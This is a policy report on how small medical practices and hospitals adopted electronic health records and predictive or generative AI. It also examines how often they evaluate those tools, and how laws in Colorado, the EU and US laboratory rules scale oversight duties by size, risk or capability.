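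| Believe the EHR helps them deliver better care* | 74% | 80% |

*Among physicians who had an EHR. The differences in workflow and training are small enough to be due to chance.

The gaps in adoption and payments are large, but the physicians who enrolled may already have been more willing to change. To enroll, they had to sign an agreement to work toward meaningful use. Some of those who didn't enroll may have had no interest in electronic records or the federal money, but the researchers had no data on their reasons. The payment figures are especially vulnerable to this problem because they compare physicians who had promised to pursue the payments with physicians who hadn't. An earlier government study, mentioned by Healthcare Dive, found that Medicare doctors who worked with a center were twice as likely to receive payments, compared with almost six times as likely in the 2014 data.

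Other flaws in the comparison could make the centers look less useful than they were. A quarter of the physicians who hadn't enrolled reported getting help from a center or an affiliate, perhaps at a public workshop. Only 46 percent of those who had enrolled reported such help, possibly because many centers worked under other names. The centers probably sped up adoption in small practices, but how much is uncertain.

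Assisted practices did not appear to find the change easier. About half of the practices in each group struggled with workflow and with training. The centers may have failed to reduce these difficulties, or they may have brought practices that started with worse problems up to the average. The researchers had no survey from before the program, so they could not tell which.

Assisted physicians were also less likely to believe that their EHR improved care. American Institutes for Research suggests that the centers brought in skeptical doctors who felt compelled to adopt a system, while doctors who adopted one without help had wanted it. If so, the program spread EHRs beyond the doctors who were already enthusiastic, as Congress intended. But in either group, a doctor's opinion of her EHR is weak evidence of whether it works.

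### Which gaps closed

The gap in ownership has mostly closed. By 2024, 95 percent of office-based physicians had an EHR of any kind and 91 percent had a certified one, by ONC's figures. Hospitals started behind physicians but reached high adoption sooner. According to ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026), 9 percent of hospitals and 17 percent of physicians had an EHR in 2008. By 2014 the figures were 76 and 51 percent. By 2024 more than 99 percent of hospitals had a certified system, with little variation by size or critical access status, according to Kobus-McAllister's *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels*.

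Larger medical practices were still ahead of smaller ones in adopting electronic records in 2014, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than 80 percent of ambulatory docs using EHRs*. ONC's last brief, *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008-2024*, finds that certified systems were more common in some practice settings than in others. But 95 percent of all physicians use an EHR, so the gap between small and large practices is probably much narrower than it was in 2011.

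Federal money may have sped up adoption without being essential to it. The share of physicians with any EHR had already doubled between 2004 and 2008, from 21 to 42 percent. The HITECH Act also excluded mental health and substance use facilities from its payments, as TechTarget explains. Yet 68 percent of them now use electronic records exclusively and another 25 percent combine them with paper, according to Hooper Lundy's *ONC Data Brief on EHR Adoption* (2026). This suggests that useful software eventually reaches organizations that aren't paid to adopt it, though it doesn't show what would have happened without the Act, because these facilities bought from a market that the subsidies had helped to build.

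Practices took longer to use the functions of an EHR than to get one. *Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation* reports that only 27 percent of the physicians who planned to apply for federal payments had systems capable of meeting the first-stage requirements. For the rest, the product was inadequate, and training would not have helped. *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records* reports that, among clinicians who joined an incentive program between 2011 and 2016, those in group practices were more likely to show meaningful use than those practicing alone. It also reports higher rates in rural counties than in urban ones, and gives the extension centers as a plausible reason.

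A 2017 survey gives a detailed breakdown by practice size for one useful function, the ability to find patients who are due for preventive or follow-up care. *Computerized Capability of Office-Based Physicians to Identify Patients* reports these results:

| Practice size | Physicians whose computer system could do this |
|---|---|
| 1 physician | 53.1% |
| 2 physicians | 70.2% |
| 3 to 5 physicians | 66.8% |
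| 6 or more physicians | 69.6% |

Only solo doctors were clearly behind, and most of their disadvantage disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics, including whether the doctor had an EHR. Of physicians with an EHR, 71.4 percent had this ability, compared with 23.4 percent of those without one. This suggests that a very small practice with a suitable system could do about as much with it as a larger practice, at least for this task.

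Practices in general still underuse some EHR functions. In NCHS's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates*, a quarter of physicians never sent patient information electronically to clinicians outside their organization, and nearly one in ten didn't know whether their EHR was certified. That uncertainty may explain why NCHS counts only 83.6 percent with a certified system, while ONC reports 91 percent for the same year.

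There is much less evidence that practices learned to judge their systems. The testing bodies examined each product before installation, but an EHR can behave differently once a clinic has configured it and connected it to other software. The program also required some testing of products in real use, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, a study of hospital medication software, concludes that the program's evaluations after installation "were never effective". This failure affected hospitals as well as small practices, so small size alone can't explain it.

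Meaningful use taught practices to produce statistics about their own patients, which is one of the skills they need for monitoring. An assisted practice that reports how many of its diabetic patients have high blood sugar has learned to define a group, extract its records and count outcomes. But the result describes the care, and the practice would need a further comparison to learn what the software contributed to it. If blood sugar control gets worse, the cause could be a faulty reminder in the EHR, a drug shortage or a change in who comes to the clinic.

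Small practices often depended on outsiders even for these statistics. A New York City program helped 550 independent practices install EHRs and collected their data centrally. *Sustained Improvement in Clinical Preventive Service Delivery Among Independent Primary Care Practices* used that data to show that preventive care improved in 151 of the practices. Most of these practices were small, with an average of 2.6 clinicians. The analysis excluded 90 others that did not transmit data at all three required points. It also had no unassisted practices for comparison, so it can't show that the EHRs caused the improvement.

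A later project in Oklahoma accepted only practices that already had an EHR, but it still sent advisers to help them record data on heart disease prevention and produce performance reports. It also gave them charts comparing their results with those of other practices, which none of them could have made alone. *Disseminating, implementing, and evaluating patient-centered outcomes to improve cardiovascular care* estimates that Oklahoma had 2,047 primary care practices for adults, and that fewer than 25 of them had more than ten clinicians. Nearly every practice in the state was therefore small enough to have qualified for priority help from an extension center.

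### How far AI resembles electronic records

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* compares the spread of AI in medicine with the spread of EHRs and presents the extension centers as a model. The history supports part of that comparison. Money and legal pressure got EHRs into practices faster than the practices learned to use them. In early 2012, 55 percent had EHRs but only 7 percent had shown meaningful use. The history also gives some reason for optimism, because the share showing meaningful use rose to 48 percent within sixteen months, when practices had a clear list of tasks, a payment for completing them and someone to call. Practices had no such support for judging the software, and there is little sign that they learned to do so by using it.

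The comparison is weaker for AI that arrives inside an EHR. Installing an EHR was a major decision, and physicians then needed about five months to return to their previous productivity. The disruption discouraged small practices, but it also made them think about the software and gave an extension center an obvious time to offer help. An AI feature that appears in a routine update needs no contract or installation, so small practices may get AI almost as early as large ones, but without the time to prepare. If so, the old gap in EHR ownership between small and large practices would be a poor guide to who has AI, and the gap in how well they can judge it would appear sooner.

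Relying on the EHR company also has advantages. The company already supports almost every practice that uses its software, and most physicians who received its help with installation were satisfied. But a company that helps its customers run a feature has less reason to help them discover that the feature works badly. The extension centers' experience suggests that local advisers would struggle to make the company provide that help.

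Many physicians have also moved into larger organizations since 2009. In the 2024 NCHS survey, 49.7 percent worked at a location owned by physicians, while 27.5 percent worked at one owned by a hospital or an academic medical center. A three-doctor clinic in a hospital system may be able to call on the system's analysts, so counting clinicians at each site would exaggerate how many sites lack support. A physician-owned practice isn't necessarily small either, since some have hundreds of doctors. The practices most like those the centers served are both small and independent, and they now make up a smaller part of American medicine than when the program began.

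For the practices that remain, oversight of AI would be harder to support than the adoption of EHRs was. A doctor who has learned to order prescriptions electronically can keep doing it after the adviser leaves, but someone has to repeat an AI evaluation whenever the model or the patients change. The extension centers' grants ran out by January 2016, and only 22 centers had secured money to continue. Many of their staff had left for hospitals, health systems and software vendors, and the centers expected that most small practices would not or could not pay for help. They also worried that practices would stop at the first stage of meaningful use once the visits ended.

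The funding was also modest. The $720 million comes to about $24,000 for each of the nearly 30,000 practices over the whole program. At $100 an hour, that would pay for about two audits of the kind Lu and colleagues carried out at Stanford, each covering one AI model.

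## Which organizations evaluate the AI they use

Hospitals have more money and staff than small medical practices. The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals about their software every year with federal funding, and has asked whether they evaluate their AI. In 2024 it wrote to the chief executive of every US hospital and asked for a reply from whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results. The 2,253 respondents made up 51 percent of the country's non-federal acute care hospitals.

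Chang and colleagues gave more weight to types of hospital that were less likely to respond, based on traits such as size, ownership and region. Weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had little AI work to report, so the national figures may be somewhat too high.

The analysis covers predictive AI, meaning models that produce a classification or a risk score, such as a patient's risk of readmission. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used such models in their EHR, up from 66 percent in 2023. The AHA asked these hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system. It asked separately about accuracy, bias, and evaluation or monitoring after the model was in use. Hospitals could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

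The AHA did not ask hospitals how they had evaluated their models. A hospital that had looked up 20 charts per model could answer "all models", and so could one that had spent 115 hours on each, as Lu and colleagues did at Stanford.

### Independent hospitals are furthest behind

The first column of figures below covers all hospitals of each type. The other three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and show how many evaluated all or most of their models.

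| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Evaluated for accuracy | Evaluated for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
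| Uses the leading EHR vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another EHR vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Chang and colleagues don't state the cutoff for this breakdown, but its figures average to their national rates for "all or most models", which are 71 percent for accuracy, 57 percent for bias and 58 percent for monitoring.

Whether a hospital belongs to a system seems to matter much more than its size. The share of hospitals that evaluate accuracy is only 9 percentage points higher among the largest than among the smallest, but 35 points higher among system members than among independent hospitals. Critical access hospitals are also more likely to evaluate accuracy than independent hospitals as a group, presumably because many belong to systems. But an independent hospital may also be small, poor and rural, and the table's simple comparisons can't show how much each factor contributes.

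Evaluation rates differ by EHR vendor almost as much as by system membership. Among hospitals that use AI, 80 percent of those with Epic, the leading vendor, evaluated most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 percent of those with other vendors. Epic's software may make evaluation easier, but hospitals that can afford Epic may also have more money for analysts.

The figure for system members probably overstates how much testing happens at each site, because the AHA's question counts evaluation with data from the hospital "or health system". A system can test a model on all its patients together, and every member can then report an evaluation. At Mass General Brigham, for example, the two critical access hospitals had less than 2 percent of the sepsis cases, so the system's overall result would hardly have changed if the model had failed at both.

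For-profit hospitals may show the same effect. They report nearly identical rates for accuracy, bias and monitoring (83, 83 and 81 percent), which could mean that a few large chains gave one answer for all their hospitals. If so, the survey contains fewer separate judgments than it has respondents.

Nearly every hospital that uses AI has put someone in charge of evaluating it. When the American Hospital Association asked who was accountable for evaluation, only 3 percent chose "none of the above," and 66 percent had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI. Yet 29 percent did not report evaluating most of their models for accuracy.

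Even wealthy institutions differ in how they evaluate AI. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told the podcast Tradeoffs about her interviews at 13 academic medical centers. Some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided which tools to use. Only four described considering equity in their process.

### Why published rates range from 61 to 82 percent

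Chang and colleagues report that 82 percent of AI-using hospitals evaluated predictive AI for accuracy in 2024. A *Health Affairs* study led by Nong found that only 61 percent evaluated it for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Both studies use the AHA's survey, but their figures describe different years and, more importantly, different amounts of evaluation.

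| Hospitals that evaluated for accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most of their models | 63% | 71% |
| Some or few of their models | 17% | 11% |
| Any of their models | 80% | 82% |

The 82 percent includes hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models. The 61 percent almost certainly counts only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models, because Chang and colleagues report 63 percent for that group in the same year and 80 percent for hospitals that evaluated any model. The share of hospitals doing some evaluation therefore barely changed between the two years, but more of them evaluated most of their models.

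The stricter measure is more useful for judging oversight. A hospital that has tested only one of its ten models counts toward the 82 percent, although it does not know how the other nine perform on its patients.

A third analysis, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), gives a less favorable result. It also used the 2024 survey but included hospitals whose predictive models ran outside the EHR. In this wider group, 66 percent of hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy. Only 47 percent evaluated most or all of them for both accuracy and bias and also monitored most of them after launch, while 33 percent did none of the three for most of their models.

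Hospitals reported all of these themselves. A hospital could report an evaluation after checking only how often a score was right. Califf had a much higher standard in mind when he doubted that any American health system could validate AI.

### How many hospitals use AI they haven't evaluated

The evaluation rates leave out hospitals that don't use predictive AI. To find how common unevaluated AI is among all hospitals of a given type, one has to combine the two rates:

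Share of hospitals using mostly unevaluated AI = u × (1 − v)

Here u is the share of hospitals that use predictive AI, and v is the share of those hospitals that report evaluating all or most of their models.

| Measure | System members | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2024 | 86% × 24% ≈ 21% | 37% × 59% ≈ 22% |
| Bias, 2024 | 86% × 38% ≈ 33% | 37% × 69% ≈ 26% |
| Monitoring after launch, 2024 | 86% × 38% ≈ 33% | 37% × 62% ≈ 23% |
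| Accuracy, 2023 | 81% × 34% ≈ 28% | 31% × 56% ≈ 17% |

For accuracy in 2024, unevaluated AI is almost equally common among independent hospitals and system members. Independent hospitals are much less likely to evaluate their models, but also much less likely to have any. For bias and monitoring, unevaluated AI is more common among system members. Critical access hospitals show the same pattern as independents. About 21 percent of them use predictive AI without reporting that they evaluated most of it for accuracy, about the same share as other hospitals.

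The calculation counts "don't know" as not evaluating. Of all hospitals using AI, 15 percent gave that answer for accuracy, 21 percent for bias and 18 percent for monitoring. This seems fair for a hospital on its own, since an evaluation that the head of IT has never heard of is unlikely to have much influence. But in a large system, headquarters may have tested a model without telling the person who filled in the survey, so the share of system members counted as not evaluating may be too high. The adoption rates, by contrast, leave out hospitals that didn't know whether they used predictive AI.

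Only 460 independent hospitals answered the question about use, and roughly 170 of them used predictive AI, so their 41 percent evaluation rate has a margin of error of about 7 points. The difference between 21 and 22 percent is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

Since 2023, the share of system members using mostly unevaluated AI has fallen from 28 to 21 percent because evaluation became more common. Among independent hospitals, the share rose from 17 to 22 percent because more of them adopted AI and their evaluation rate did not improve. This rise could be due to chance, and the AHA changed the answer options for its question about AI use between the two surveys.

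Some hospitals with little capacity to evaluate AI therefore don't use it at all. This protects patients from bad models but also denies them good ones. Nong described under-resourced hospitals as having "two bad choices", which are to use tools they can't validate or to avoid AI and miss any benefit it offers. Some hospitals may have avoided AI out of caution, after looking at a model and deciding they couldn't check it, while others may simply have an EHR that doesn't include one.

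If independent hospitals adopted predictive AI at the same rate as hospitals that belong to a system, and evaluated it no more often than they do now, about 51 percent of them (86% × 59%) would be using mostly unevaluated models. A policy that helped them buy AI without helping them test it would push the share toward that figure.

Everson and colleagues report that 69 percent of hospitals belong to a hospital system, so about two thirds of the hospitals using mostly unevaluated AI belong to one. A program aimed only at small independent hospitals would miss most of them, though a system can presumably correct the problem at many hospitals at once.

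The same arithmetic applies outside health care. How much unevaluated AI a group has depends on both its adoption rate and its evaluation rate, so adoption statistics alone aren't enough to tell which group has more. Small firms or local governments could use AI less than large ones and still have more unevaluated AI if they evaluate a smaller share of what they use.

### Why low adoption may not protect small hospitals for long

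Hospitals stay out of the calculation only as long as using AI is a choice they can decline or postpone. The latest figures suggest that this is changing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes the AHA's 2025 survey, which had a 55 percent response rate. It reports that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI, which produces text such as visit notes and draft messages. A year earlier, Everson and colleagues found that 32 percent used it within their EHR and another 25 percent planned to within a year. Some of the increase arises because the new figure also includes tools outside the EHR, but use within the EHR still roughly doubled, to 61 percent.

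In 2025, 69 percent of hospitals used predictive AI. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 71 percent because Richwine and colleagues counted models outside the EHR, which raises the rate, and kept hospitals that answered "don't know" in the total, which lowers it.

Small hospitals are catching up faster in generative AI than in predictive AI. After adjustment for other characteristics, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but did not clearly differ in their use of generative AI. Hospitals in health systems were 24 points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Richwine and colleagues suggest that hospitals see note-writing tools as less risky, and that these tools depend less on well-structured data.

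A hospital's EHR vendor strongly influences what AI it uses, so the hospital can start using AI without being able to judge it. Even after adjustment, Epic's customers were about 20 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to use either kind of AI. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77 percent relied entirely on tools from their EHR vendor.

Everson and colleagues found signs of this in the 2024 data. They compared hospitals that already used generative AI in their EHR with hospitals that planned to within a year. Hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to have started already than hospitals that did only one. Careful evaluators may have been waiting for better evidence. Hospitals that got predictive models from their EHR developer were 22 percentage points more likely to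 have started already than hospitals that used only other sources. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show that evaluation made any hospital wait, but it suggests that the first hospitals to use a new kind of AI are not necessarily the best prepared to check it.

It is less clear how many hospitals check their generative AI. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes questions about evaluating generative tools for accuracy and bias and monitoring them after launch, but Richwine and colleagues' analysis covers only adoption, uses and sources. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept these questions for its next survey and added AI agents, such as ones that schedule appointments, to the list of tools hospitals might use.

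### Rural hospitals

Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, compared 1,018 rural and 1,301 urban hospitals in the AHA's 2023 survey, according to KGOU's *AI use is growing in healthcare*. Of the rural hospitals, 51 percent used predictive AI, compared with 81 percent of the urban ones. Chang and colleagues' figures for the same year are slightly lower, at 48 and 77 percent. Remoteness may matter too. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, described in Arkansas Business' *Digital Divide Widens for Rural Arkansas Hospitals*, finds lower adoption at hospitals that aren't next to a metropolitan area.

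Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 60 percent of rural hospitals using AI evaluated most of their models for accuracy, compared with 75 percent of urban ones. Given that year's adoption rates, about 22 percent of all rural hospitals and 20 percent of all urban hospitals used mostly unevaluated AI. Low patient numbers partly explain the weak evaluation, as the earlier sample-size calculations showed. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* adds that rural sites may lack the analysts to adapt or maintain a model.

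Whitacre also found that rural hospitals were less likely than urban hospitals to use AI for treatment recommendations, about equally likely to use it for billing, and more likely to use it to find high-risk outpatients who need follow-up. This last use is closest to the three-doctor practice's hospitalization score, and it seems to get less scrutiny than some others. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local evaluation than those that used them for outpatient follow-up.

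Rural hospitals were almost twice as likely to use models from their EHR developer as to build their own or hire another company. Those that belonged to a hospital system or were financially healthier were more likely to use AI at all. Whitacre's paper was still under peer review in June 2026, according to Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026).

Two Oklahoma hospitals illustrate what a larger hospital network can provide. Mercy Hospital in Ada belongs to one, and its chief medical officer says that Mercy's data scientists and health professionals vet AI before, during and after its introduction. Newman Memorial, a critical access hospital in Shattuck, uses a tool that turns recorded conversations into draft notes for clinicians to verify and sign. Its chief executive, Tom Vasko, told KGOU that the hospital had not quantified how its operations had changed since it introduced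 its AI tools.

Short staffing is a more plausible explanation than lack of interest, at least at hospitals of this kind. Vasko sits on the advisory board of the Coalition for Health AI, which promotes responsible use of the technology, so lack of interest is unlikely. An executive at Avo, which sells AI tools to about 30 rural hospitals, described critical access hospitals where the only biller may also do the IT work. Avo has a reason to present its customers as short of staff, but a hospital staffed that way would have nobody to run an evaluation.

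### Medical practices

Less information is available about medical practices, and most of it concerns policies and use rather than evaluation. The Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), which represents practice managers, runs single-question polls of practice leaders. In its January 20, 2026 poll, 20 percent of 328 respondents had AI governance or a formal AI policy, 22 percent were working on one, 56 percent had neither, and 2 percent were unsure (Harrop, 2026). In a related MGMA survey in late 2024, 73 percent of organizations had no formal governance structure for AI, so practices may be making progress, though the questions differed.

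Having an AI policy also doesn't mean that an organization monitors its AI systems. The leaders who were writing policies concentrated on which uses to allow, what data staff may enter, privacy and approval. A practice could settle all of these without learning whether a tool was accurate, though they are sensible places to start, since an employee who pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot can do immediate harm.

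Use is growing faster than the rules for it. In an MGMA poll of August 4, 2026, also described by Harrop (2026), 83 percent of 189 respondents used AI in at least some patient visits, up from 71 percent a year before. The share using it in more than a quarter of visits rose from 24 to 45 percent. If the same practices had answered the January and August polls and none had adopted a policy in between, at least 39 percent would have been using AI in visits without having a policy or preparing one. Some practices probably adopted one, so the true figure could be lower.

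AI has also not clearly freed up time that practices could spend on oversight. When MGMA asked leaders how AI had affected their staff's workload, 29 percent mentioned a reduction, and about a third of those said work had also shifted to other tasks. Another 27 percent described only a shift, and 30 percent saw no real change.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 individual physicians in January and February of that year. The AMA reports that 81 percent use or are aware of AI in their practice, but that figure combines the 72 percent who named at least one use with the 9 percent who weren't sure which AI uses their practice offered. Those 9 percent may be relying on output they don't recognize as AI, which would make case review very difficult.

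Many of the others have had little preparation. Of the physicians who answered the question about training, 27 percent had received none in AI from any source, and only about 8 percent had received "a lot". Most also seem to expect someone else to do the testing. When the AMA asked what would help them adopt AI, 88 percent rated it important that a "trusted entity" validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time.

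The AMA's respondents are a poor guide to small practices. Their median practice had 26 physicians, so at least half worked in practices more than twice the ten-clinician limit for a small one. Only 11 percent practiced alone. Harrop does not break down either MGMA poll by practice size, so a practice with three doctors could count as much as a group with hundreds.

None of these surveys measures how many small practices have tested a tool on their own patients, how many minutes their doctors have to check a draft, or whether anyone there has the skill to compare a risk score with later hospitalizations. Independent hospitals are the nearest comparison, and only 41 percent of those that use predictive AI evaluate most of it for accuracy. A three-doctor practice has far fewer staff than even a small hospital, so it is probably less likely to do so.

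Low adoption may also protect practices less than it protects independent hospitals, because 83 percent of MGMA's respondents already use AI in visits. Many of these tools draft notes, though, which are easier to check than risk scores because a doctor can compare a note with the visit she has just finished.

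## Scaling oversight duties by size, risk or capability

Lawmakers could set lighter oversight duties for deployers with less capacity, but they have to decide whether those duties should depend on the deployer's size, on how much harm the tool can do, or on whether the deployer has shown that it can oversee the tool. All three designs already exist in law, though the best examples of the last two come from rules for medical laboratories, not AI.

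### Colorado's threshold of 50 employees

A size-based rule sets a threshold, usually a number of employees, and deployers below it have lighter oversight duties. Its main attraction is simplicity. A firm knows immediately whether it qualifies, and a regulator can confirm this from the payroll without examining any software.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used such a threshold. It covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing and health care. Every deployer had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system. Larger deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, check annually that it was not causing discrimination, and publish a summary on their websites. The impact assessment had to describe how the deployer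 monitored the system after launch and any performance measures it used.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, or the equivalent in part-time staff, could skip the program, the assessments, the annual check and the website summary. In return, they had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed and show consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had given them. They also could not train the system on their own data, and the system could not learn from that data later.

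Small deployers still had to tell people about the AI before a decision, give reasons for an unfavorable one, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The act excused them from most system monitoring but left them with case review, which a small organization is better equipped to do. It didn't assign the monitoring to anyone else. Small deployers had no specific duty to look for discrimination, but they had to report any they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

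The condition about data could even have made some systems less accurate, because a small clinic would have lost its relief if it tuned a model on its own records, as all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' sepsis study had done. Legislators presumably reasoned that a deployer that trains a system has become partly a developer.

The main flaw in this design is that headcount is a poor measure of how many people a system affects. A lender with 45 employees could score 100,000 applicants a year, while a clinic with 60 employees might see 10,000 patients. The act softened the rule above the threshold by requiring a larger deployer's program only to be reasonable for its "size and complexity". Still, hiring a fiftieth employee would have triggered a whole set of duties at once.

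### The law that replaced it

The duties in the 2024 act were to begin in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to June. In April the AI company xAI sued to stop the act. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* reports that a federal court order of April 27 blocked enforcement during the lawsuit.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments, and the duty of reasonable care. The new act has no threshold for small deployers, but they have little need for one, because most of the duties that the old threshold lifted from them no longer apply to large deployers either. It covers decisions made from January 1, 2027.

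Its main oversight duty begins after a system has contributed to an unfavorable decision, such as a refused loan. If the person asks, the deployer must offer "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must meet four conditions:

- The reviewer considers "relevant, available primary evidence".
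- The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This definition is more specific than the competence requirement in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The condition about primary evidence is especially useful because it requires opening the chart, the step a hurried doctor is most likely to skip. The definition includes authority, skill and information but sets no minimum time for review. It would also be difficult to prove that a reviewer defaults to the system, because one who upheld 98 of its last 100 decisions may not have checked them, or the system may have been nearly always right.

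The "commercially reasonable" standard adjusts the duty to its cost. Under the attorney general's draft rules, relevant factors would include the deployer's size and capacity, the cost of review and the number of available reviewers, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). This can spare a small landlord from hiring a specialist to reconsider a minor decision, but it also gives deployers with nobody qualified to review a decision the strongest grounds for not reviewing it. The draft limits this by presuming that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need.

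Technology companies want a narrower duty. CCIA (2026), one of their trade groups, argues that review rights for routine operational matters would use up resources needed for people who lose a job or are turned down for one. CCIA's members would benefit from fewer duties, but reviewers' time is limited, and trivial complaints would leave less of it for serious ones.

The regulator will be short of capacity too. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the deployer 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 to implement the act in the first year, assuming the work would need two fifths of one full-time employee.

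The start date is also uncertain. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. On October 8, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. But xAI had sued over the 2024 act, so it is unclear how far the suspension applies to the new one. The attorney general also has to adopt final rules before January 1, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* listed the public hearing for October 26. Colorado also faces federal pressure. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws names the 2024 act, which Colorado had already repealed.

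### Patients get less protection than job applicants

Both Colorado acts make exceptions for organizations covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects patients' data. These organizations include nearly every practice that bills insurers electronically. The 2024 act exempted their AI recommendations about care if the recommendations were not high-risk and a clinician had to act to implement them. The new act exempts the organizations from most of its provisions, whatever the risk, except when they make decisions about employment.

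When a company handles patient data for a practice, as an EHR company usually does, the exemption also covers its services to that practice. The hypothetical three-doctor practice therefore seems to have no right under the act to the documentation that developers will give other deployers, such as a tool's known limitations and instructions for monitoring it.

The practice will give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and it can include this notice with its others. Patients will get a fuller explanation only if the practice uses AI to decide who qualifies for financial assistance.

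If the practice uses AI to screen applicants for a receptionist's job, a rejected applicant can request a human review. A frail patient who gets no follow-up call because her risk score is too low has no such right under the act. Legislators may have relied on medical licensing and federal health law to protect her. But the federal rule on decision support tools, 45 CFR 92.210, concerns discrimination, so it would not help if the score were equally inaccurate for everyone.

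### What the EU gives small firms

The EU's AI Act also makes allowances for size, but most of them help developers. Small and medium-sized developers, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, can write simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management systems to their size. Since July 2026, much of this relief has also covered small mid-caps, which are larger firms with fewer than 750 employees.

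The Act requires governments to offer small firms training and advice, and it limits the fines those firms can face. The maximum fine for a deployer that neglects its duties under Article 26 is normally €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small firm it is the lower of the two. A clinic with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

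A three-doctor clinic that uses a high-risk system has the same duty as a hospital group to assign a competent person to oversee it. A lower maximum fine limits the financial harm to the clinic if it fails, but doesn't give it anyone who can do the work.

### Sorting tools by risk, as laboratory law does

A risk-based rule sets oversight duties according to the tool instead of the organization using it. American law has done this with laboratory tests since the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988. Under CLIA, a clinic can run "waived" tests with very little oversight. These are simple and carry little risk of a wrong result, such as urine pregnancy tests and many finger-prick glucose tests. The clinic must register, pay a fee and follow the manufacturer's instructions. Federal law sets no qualifications for the staff who run the tests, and inspectors don't visit routinely.

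More complex tests require a laboratory with qualified staff, quality controls, regular inspections and, for many tests, outside checks of its accuracy. A small practice can still offer these tests by sending samples to such a laboratory.

The FDA decides which tests qualify as waived. A manufacturer that wants a waiver for a new test generally has to show that people without laboratory training get accurate results with it in ordinary clinics. CLIA is a promising model for AI because it requires evidence about the test and its users together before small clinics rely on the test, and the manufacturer collects that evidence once for all of them.

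A similar rule for AI could require a developer to show that ordinary doctors with an ordinary workload catch most of the serious errors in its tool's drafts. A tool that answers questions about appointments might pass, but one that gives medical advice could well fail, given how many faulty drafts physicians missed in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

The comparison with laboratory tests has limits, though. Unlike a pregnancy test, which works by the same chemistry in every clinic, a risk model can be accurate in one place and poor in another. An EHR company can also change a model overnight, whereas a test kit stays the same until the manufacturer sells a new version. The same drafting tool may be used to answer questions about parking and about chest pain, so a regulator would have to classify its uses separately.

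Waived users also don't always follow the few rules they have. When the federal Medicare agency surveyed waived laboratories in the early 2000s, it found that some lacked the current instructions or skipped the quality checks in them. A practice that receives its AI in a routine update may be even less likely to read the instructions.

### Letting deployers use only what they can oversee

CLIA's rules for complex tests are an example of the capability-based design, because a laboratory may run these tests only if it can show that it is able to. For many of the tests, an outside program sends the laboratory samples several times a year without revealing the correct results. The laboratory typically has to get at least four out of five right, and it can lose permission to run the test if it fails repeatedly.

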